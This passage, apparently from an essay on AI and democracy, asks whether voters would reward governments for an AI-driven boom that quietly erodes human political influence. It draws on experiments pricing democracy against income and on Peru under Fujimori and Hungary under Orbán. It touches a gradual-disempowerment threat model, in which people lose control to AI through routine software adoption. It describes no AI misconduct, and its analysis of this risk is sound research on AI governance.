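| All countries slow AI: 3% and 3% | +1 point | 0 points |

If voters compare their country's growth with other countries', a worldwide boom wins the government no votes, and even a small penalty for lost influence could lose it some. But a government that slowed AI while others did not would be in serious trouble with voters, even if growth stayed at a rate they once considered good. This would give governments an electoral reason to race on AI, in addition to the economic and military reasons that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

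An agreement between countries would remove that electoral reason. If all of them slowed AI together, governments that voters judge against other countries would lose nothing, while governments judged by a fixed standard would each lose 3 points. When voters compare countries, slowing AI is therefore riskier for a government acting alone but easier for governments acting together.

People might also compare losses across countries. A worker whose job matters less than it used to may blame the government less if the same thing is happening in every neighbouring country. The government would then get little credit for a worldwide boom and little blame for a worldwide loss of influence.

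Voters' judgments also depend on which countries they compare their own with. In *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026), a survey in Mexico, respondents preferred to see their local government compared with nearby places. If this also holds between countries, Germans would compare Germany with France or Austria before the United States. A European government might then slow AI without voters punishing it much, as long as its neighbours did the same.

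Voters who compare their country with others can still credit their government for growth it did not produce. Hayes and her co-authors give the example of an American slowdown that hurts Brazil but hardly affects Uruguay, which trades less with the United States. Uruguayans who compare themselves with Brazil will praise their government for escaping the slump, although it did nothing to avoid it. Likewise, a country that had a major chip industry before the AI boom would outgrow its neighbours, and voters might credit whoever happened to be in office.

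### Claiming the boom

Governments claim credit for growth before voters have worked out who deserves it. On his second day in office in January 2025, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The money was to come from private investors, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun the year before. The following month, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, mostly from private and foreign investors, and compared it to Stargate.

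Leaders make such announcements to persuade voters that the boom reflects the government's competence. In Alesina and Rosenthal's terms, a leader who succeeds might raise the share of growth that voters credit to the government from a tenth to a half. But voters would apply the same share when growth is bad. If the boom ended and growth fell 4 points below normal, they would attribute 2 points of the shortfall to incompetence instead of 0.4, so the leader would take five times as much blame.

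Trump does not seem to have got much credit for growth, since most voters in the 2026 midterms thought his policies had held it back. They were judging the economy in general, so this doesn't show whom they would credit for AI investment. But it is evidence against the idea that a president can get credit for a boom just by presiding over it and praising it.

The pattern also differs from the attribution errors in the oil and trade studies, where incumbents gained from good luck and lost from bad luck. In 2026, voters blamed the president for high prices but didn't credit him for growth. This matches the imbalance Stantcheva found in how people explain raises and inflation. An accountant whose pay rises because AI makes her more productive might credit herself or the software for the raise, but blame the government for her electricity bill.

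Opponents can also attack politicians for their close association with the industry, as in Sherrod Brown's Ohio campaign. A politician who attends a data centre's opening may persuade local voters that he brought it there, and then have to explain the noise and higher bills at the next election.

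## Whether voters give up political control for prosperity

Even a government that got full credit for an AI boom could lose if voters disliked their loss of influence more than they liked the growth. The case for ratification assumes they would not. Nobody has tested this with AI, but researchers have measured how much damage to democracy people will accept in return for other things, and voters in Peru and Hungary have faced a similar choice in real elections.

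Democracy is only one part of human influence, but it is the part that researchers have managed to put a price on.

### Candidates who break democratic rules

Nearly all Americans say they support democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether their votes reflect this. In an experiment in August and September 2018, 1,691 American voters each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' traits, including party, policies, age and profession. In seven of the choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as prosecuting journalists or ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party.

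These undemocratic positions lowered a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points on average. In pairings with the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the drop was only 3.5 points. When a Republican faced a Democrat and neither held an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their own party's candidate held such a position, 54.8 percent still chose that candidate, so only about one in eight of those supporters defected. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the vast majority of the same respondents had recognised such positions as undemocratic in an earlier survey.

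Voters punished some undemocratic positions more than others. Candidates lost 16.1 points for wanting to prosecute journalists and 10.5 for supporting a governor's rule by executive order. A conviction for underpaying taxes and reports of extramarital affairs each hurt candidates more than undemocratic positions did.

Graham and Svolik explain the results with a model in which voters dislike both undemocratic behaviour and policies far from their own. With a single policy issue, it is:

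*value of a candidate = −(weight of the issue × squared distance from the voter's own position) − (weight of democracy × undemocratic position)*

The last term is 1 for a candidate with an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. Suppose public spending has a weight of 1 and democracy a weight of 0.4, and two candidates stand at 0 and 1 on a spending scale. If both respect democracy, everyone above 0.5 prefers the high spender. If the high spender takes an undemocratic position, she keeps only the voters above 0.7. But if the candidates stand further apart, at −1 and 2, she keeps everyone above about 0.57. Voters between 0.57 and 0.7 now tolerate the violation because the other candidate is so much worse for them. The experiment also found that undemocratic candidates lost more support when voters saw little difference between the candidates' policies (12.9 points) than when voters strongly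 preferred one candidate's policies (3 points).

A real election in Montana gave a similar result. The night before a special election for the US House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared how postal and election-day votes had shifted since 2016, and estimated that the assault lowered Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by 3.6 points. He lost little or no support in strongly Republican precincts, and won the election by six points.

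A boom would fairly easily outweigh a penalty this small. At Benton's rate of 1.7 points of the vote per point of growth, about two extra points of growth would make up for a loss of 3.5 points. The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect rapid AI progress to add slightly more than that. Making up for a loss of 11.7 points would take almost seven extra points of growth. The comparison is rough because the penalty comes from the United States and the reward from Latin America, and because the candidates in Graham and Svolik's study offered policies, not growth.

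Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, comes closer to the question of prosperity by testing whether voters excuse undemocratic behaviour by competent leaders. More than 14,000 people in the United States, Britain, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea each rated ten pairs of invented candidates, who had one of five levels of competence. Undemocratic behaviour reduced support for competent and incompetent candidates by about the same amount, which suggests that competence did not excuse it.

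But a large enough advantage in competence outweighed the penalty. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, reproduced the results and converted them into probabilities. Respondents had about a 26 percent chance of being "very unlikely" to support the least competent democratic candidates, and about a 20 percent chance of being "very unlikely" to support the most competent undemocratic ones. Growth and perceived loss work the same way in the earlier example with invented numbers, where each has a separate effect on the vote.

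### The price of free elections

Experiments in which people choose between societies instead of candidates give more hopeful results. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in whether they had free elections and public health insurance, how equal and rich they were, whether effort or connections mattered more, and what the respondent would earn there.

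Including personal income makes it possible to calculate a price:

*price of free elections = effect of free elections on the rating ÷ effect of one extra average income on the rating*

If, for example, free elections raise a society's rating by 1 point and an extra average income raises it by 0.5 points, people would need two extra average incomes to make up for losing elections. Adserà and colleagues estimate that Americans would need an extra 219 percent of average income to accept a society without free elections, or about $13,000 more each month for someone with the average income of $6,000 a month. Americans would need only 54 percent more to accept losing public health insurance.

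However, no respondent saw an offer close to that size. Incomes in the experiment ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so two societies could differ by at most 0.45 of an average income. Calculating the American price requires assuming that the effect of income keeps growing at the same rate up to a difference almost five times as large.

*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026) repeated the same researchers' earlier experiment with incomes from about a third to nearly three times the average. It covered eight countries in the spring of 2025, with around 2,000 people in most of them. Americans' price for giving up elections was now about 100 percent of average income in the main estimates, although the abstract puts it at twice the average income.

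| Country and date of survey | Extra income that would make up for losing free elections, as a share of average income |
|---|---|
| Brazil, 2021–22 | 168% |
| France, 2021–22 | 236% |
| United States, 2021–22 | 219% |
| Argentina, 2025 | close to 200% |
| United States, 2025 | about 100% |
| Mexico, 2025 | about 100% |
| China, India and Singapore, 2025 | about 30% or less |

The later experiment used a different survey firm and added public safety to the list of traits, which gave respondents something else to weigh. Its lower American figure therefore isn't evidence that Americans came to care less about elections. The difference does show how much these estimates depend on the design of the experiment.

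Even the lower price is far more than a normal boom would add to incomes. Growth of 5 percent a year raises incomes by about 22 percent over a four-year term, and doubling them in that time would take growth of almost 19 percent a year. In the 2025 survey, the price also rose with income. In most countries, people whose imaginary income was below average would have given up elections for an extra 20 to 50 percent of the national average, while those above it wanted 50 to 100 percent. Both groups valued elections about equally, but extra money mattered less to the richer one. If that holds for real incomes, a boom that made everyone richer would make people less willing to give up elections for money, and those whom AI had made poorer would be the easiest to persuade.

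### What people would give up more cheaply

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario elections continue, but other limits on those in power weaken, and people seem to care less about these.

*Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 35,000 people in 32 countries, half of them under authoritarian rule, which of two imaginary countries they would rather live in. Among democratic features, free elections mattered most to them. They cared much less about whether courts and parliament could restrain the leader, and many accepted a leader with few restraints if the country was prosperous. *Are people equally willing to trade different dimensions of democracy* found a similar ranking among 3,033 people in Australia, Canada and Britain, who were more willing to give up ways of holding governments to account than elections or political rights.

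This helps explain how Americans can value elections so highly and still vote for candidates who undermine democracy. A candidate who wants to ignore a court ruling isn't proposing to abolish elections. Some voters may also assume that the candidate doesn't mean it, or that the courts will manage to enforce the ruling.

Even the high price people put on elections may overstate their attachment to them. Respondents can turn down an imaginary $6,000 a month without having to live on less. They may also want to give a respectable answer. Mixing elections with other traits makes the purpose of the survey less obvious, but the sentence "there are no free elections" still stands out. In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a press release from Yale University, Svolik says that ordinary surveys don't show whether people will act on their democratic values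 when doing so requires a political sacrifice. Choosing between imaginary societies doesn't test this either, because the societies have no parties and no one has to vote against their own side.

Economic hardship also seems to weaken people's commitment to democratic principles. Nisbet and Mortenson (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, ran an experiment with more than 600 US residents on how they trade these principles against economic security. Northwestern University (2026), where both work, reports that support for the principles was far more conditional than in traditional surveys. By contrast, *Are people willing to trade away democracy for desirable outcomes?* finds that people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States consistently put safety and free elections first. But its respondents chose between whole societies, and such questions tend to produce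 strong support for elections.

### Why voters might remove checks on purpose

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) sets out a model in which voters can sensibly support a leader with fewer restraints. Voters who do so are therefore not necessarily careless about democracy.

The model has a majority that wants redistribution, a rich elite that doesn't, and politicians who want to take some public money for themselves. Voters decide whether the constitution should include checks and balances, such as a legislature that can block the president. The elite is too small to win that vote, but it may be able to organise and bribe politicians afterwards. The model also requires a president who has some reason of his own to favour the majority and who values an extra million less the more he already has.

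Checks on a president's power limit how much public money he can take. That also makes him cheap to bribe, so the elite can pay him and the legislators to keep taxes on the rich low. A president without checks can take more public money, so he has less use for a bribe. Voters may then prefer to let him take the money, because he passes more of the rest on to them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the government could raise 100 in taxes for redistribution. Without checks, the president keeps 20 and the majority gets 80. With checks, the majority gets all 100 if the elite fails to organise, but only 40 if the elite succeeds and bribes the politicians. If the chance that it succeeds is *q*, the majority can expect:

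*income with checks = 100 − 60 × q*

This is less than 80 if *q* is above one third, so voters who think the elite is well organised should remove the checks. Now suppose potential taxes double to 200 but the president still keeps only 20, because he has little use for more. The majority gets 180 without checks, compared with 200 with checks, or 80 if the elite organises. The majority is then better off removing the checks if *q* is above one sixth. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that checks are less likely to emerge when the elite is better organised and when inequality and potential taxes are high.

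The paper presents Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela as cases that fit its model, and its 2011 version adds evidence on voters' attitudes from a Latin American survey. But voters in these countries had other reasons to support their presidents, so the cases show that the model's explanation is possible but not that it is the main one.

An AI boom could create all of these conditions. A few companies and their owners would be very rich and well organised, and taxes on their profits would be worth a great deal to everyone else. Voters who thought the industry had bought Congress might willingly give a president sweeping powers over AI. They would then lose influence over the president while trying to stop AI companies from gaining it. The bargain also depends on the president continuing to share the money after the checks on presidential power have gone. A president who no longer needed people's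 work or taxes would have less reason to share it.

### Peru: the seizure of power came before the boom

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, when prices were rising by more than 7,000 percent a year and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path were at war with the state. By 1991 his harsh economic programme had brought inflation down to about 140 percent. On 5 April 1992, with the army's support, he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and began dismissing judges.

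Polls in Lima showed Fujimori's approval rising from a little over half to about 80 percent. Growth cannot explain this, because the economy shrank slightly in 1992. Many Peruvians regarded Congress and the courts as corrupt, and Fujimori blamed them for obstructing his fight against the guerrillas. Here the case resembles the model, in which voters remove checks they think serve someone else. But Fujimori was shrinking the state and selling public companies, not taxing the rich to pay the poor.

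Security probably mattered a great deal. In September 1992 the police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Shining Path, and the violence declined over the next few years. In the 2025 survey by Adsera and colleagues, living in a society where people are rarely afraid to walk alone at night, rather than frequently afraid, was worth about one average income to respondents in most of the eight countries. Mexicans valued free elections roughly as much. If Peruvians in the early 1990s felt the same way, restoring order could have made up for the loss of democracy even without economic growth.

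The economy boomed later, growing by about 5 percent in 1993 and more than 12 percent in 1994, while inflation fell to about 15 percent. In April 1995 Fujimori won re-election with 64 percent of the vote, against 22 percent for Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a former secretary-general of the United Nations.

In October 1993, a year and a half before they re-elected Fujimori, Peruvians voted in a referendum on his new constitution, which replaced the two houses of Congress with one and allowed the president to run again immediately. Only 52 percent voted for it, although inflation was falling, the economy was growing and Guzmán was in prison. Fujimori's share of the vote in the election was 12 points higher, which suggests that many people who re-elected him did not want the system he had built. But his popularity may also have grown in between, because the economy boomed in 1994 and the government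 spent much more on schools, roads and other local projects, paid for partly by selling state companies.

Unfair conditions explain less of the 1995 result than of later ones. Fujimori had the advantages of office, including control over public spending, but newspapers and broadcasters could still criticise him. His lead of more than 40 points was also too large for irregularities to explain.

When growth slowed to less than 3 percent in 1996, Fujimori's approval dropped from about three-quarters after the election to less than half by the end of the year. The economy grew by more than 6 percent in 1997, but his approval fell again after Congress dismissed three constitutional judges who had ruled against his running for a third term. So some Peruvians who had accepted the closing of Congress in a crisis objected to a smaller violation in better times. They may have needed him less once prices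 were stable and the guerrillas were beaten.

A recession followed in 1998. By the 2000 election, Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was bribing the owners of the main television channels for favourable coverage. Fujimori still won almost 50 percent in the first round, and won the second after his opponent withdrew in protest at fraud. Because the economy was weak and most television channels supported him, that result is much weaker evidence of what voters wanted than the 1995 result. He lost power later that year, after a leaked video showed Montesinos bribing a member of Congress.

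### Hungary: sixteen years and four elections

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán dismantled checks on his power gradually and through parliament. His party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in April 2010, after a deep recession and years of scandal under the Socialists. A two-thirds majority could change the constitution, and Fidesz wrote a new one within a year without having campaigned on it. It also enlarged the constitutional court, filled the media regulator with its own nominees, forced many judges into early retirement and rewrote the electoral law.

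Voters could judge these changes at the next four elections. The table shows the results for Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally, with average economic growth in the four calendar years before each vote.

| Election | Share of party-list votes | Share of seats | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | about 1% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | about 3.5% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | just over 3% |
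| 2026 | under 40% | just over a quarter | about 1% |

Fidesz did better after years of strong growth than after weak ones, which is consistent with economic voting. Much of the growth was a windfall, since European Union funds were worth several percent of GDP in some years. But growth alone can't explain the results, because it was about equally weak before the party's 2014 victory and its 2026 defeat.

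Much of Fidesz's power in 2014 came from the electoral rules. Its vote share fell about eight points from 2010, but it kept its two-thirds majority with 133 of 199 seats, the minimum needed to change the constitution. The new electoral law gave more weight to single-member districts, where the largest party wins even without a majority, and added a bonus for parties that won districts by wide margins. The opposition was split between the left and the far-right Jobbik, so Fidesz could win nearly every district. More than half of voters chose other parties, so it would be wrong to say that voters ratified the new constitution.

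In 2022 Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote against a united opposition. By then its allies controlled hundreds of newspapers, websites and radio stations, and the public broadcaster followed the government's line. The government had paid out large tax refunds to families and extra pensions just before the vote. Russia had invaded Ukraine less than six weeks earlier, and Orbán told voters that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war. All of this helped him at once, so nobody can say what share of his vote was a reward for growth.

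Inflation then passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest rate in the European Union. GDP shrank that year and barely grew in the next two. In early 2024 the country's president resigned over a pardon for a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Péter Magyar, a former insider, broke with Fidesz and soon led the largest opposition party, Tisza. In the election of 12 April 2026, Tisza won about 53 percent of the vote on record turnout. The rules that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party gave Tisza more than two-thirds of the seats.

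Orbán still had most of the advantages he'd had in 2022. He again warned of war and handed out money, this time as tax exemptions for mothers and extra payments to pensioners. Real wages had also been rising for two years. A forecaster who looked only at recent incomes would have expected Fidesz to do much better, so voters seem to have held the earlier price rises against it for longer than they would in Hibbs's or Bartels's models. The scandal and a credible opponent must also have mattered a lot.

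In 2020 Svolik had named Hungary among the younger democracies whose voters had failed to stop an aspiring autocrat. Voters did eventually stop him, but the result doesn't show that they did it to protect democracy. Fidesz won in 2018 and 2022 after it had done most of its damage to the courts and the media. Tisza campaigned on living costs, hospitals, corruption and recovering billions of euros that the European Union was withholding, largely because of corruption and Hungary's weakened courts. The withheld money gave Hungarians who didn't care about judicial independence a financial reason to want it back. An AI boom would give voters the opposite incentive if giving up human control made a country richer.

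Neither Peru nor Hungary is a clean test, but in both countries many voters accepted fewer checks on a leader while he seemed to be getting results, and many withdrew their support when the economy weakened. If an AI boom never faltered, voters would lack one of the main reasons that Peruvians and Hungarians had to reconsider.

### A loss that nobody announces

People in these experiments and countries could see what they were losing and who was taking it. Graham and Svolik's respondents read a sentence describing each violation. Fujimori announced the closing of Congress on television, and Hungary's parliament passed the new constitution in a recorded vote on a known date. People could lose influence to AI without any comparable event. A ministry might start using AI to assess benefit claims, then to draft the rules for assessing them, and each step would look like an ordinary software purchase.

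This difference makes ratification more likely than the experiments suggest, because voters cannot punish a loss they don't notice. Suppose they would take 11.7 points from a government if they saw the whole loss. If they see only a fifth of it, the penalty shrinks to 2.3 points. If the full penalty is 3.5 points, as in Graham and Svolik's realistic contests, it shrinks to 0.7, and at Benton's rate less than half a point of extra growth would offset it.

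Even voters who noticed the loss might not know whom to blame, because companies would have built the systems, officials bought them and several governments approved the budgets. Voters might also have nobody else to vote for if both main parties relied on AI to the same extent. By contrast, when Graham and Svolik measured the penalty for undemocratic candidates, the opponent always had a clean record.

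Voters in the wealthy democracies where an AI boom seems most likely to start may also be less alert to losses of political control than voters in Peru or Hungary. *When democratic experience distorts democracy* (Frederiksen 2021) finds, using data from 43 countries, that citizens punish governments for violating democratic principles in young democracies but not in old ones.

The lack of a culprit could help voters resist in one way. Party loyalty protected most of the undemocratic candidates in the American experiment, because their supporters didn't want the other side to win. Fewer people would defend a loss of influence out of loyalty if neither party had caused it, and Americans' unease about AI already extends well beyond one party. But a government can lose votes over that unease only if people connect it with something the government did. This would be easiest if AI replaced people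 in a single visible step. If a parliament voted to let AI systems decide all criminal cases, for example, voters would know what had changed and which members had supported it. Most people would find it much harder to object to ten years of software purchases that left judges approving whatever the system recommended.
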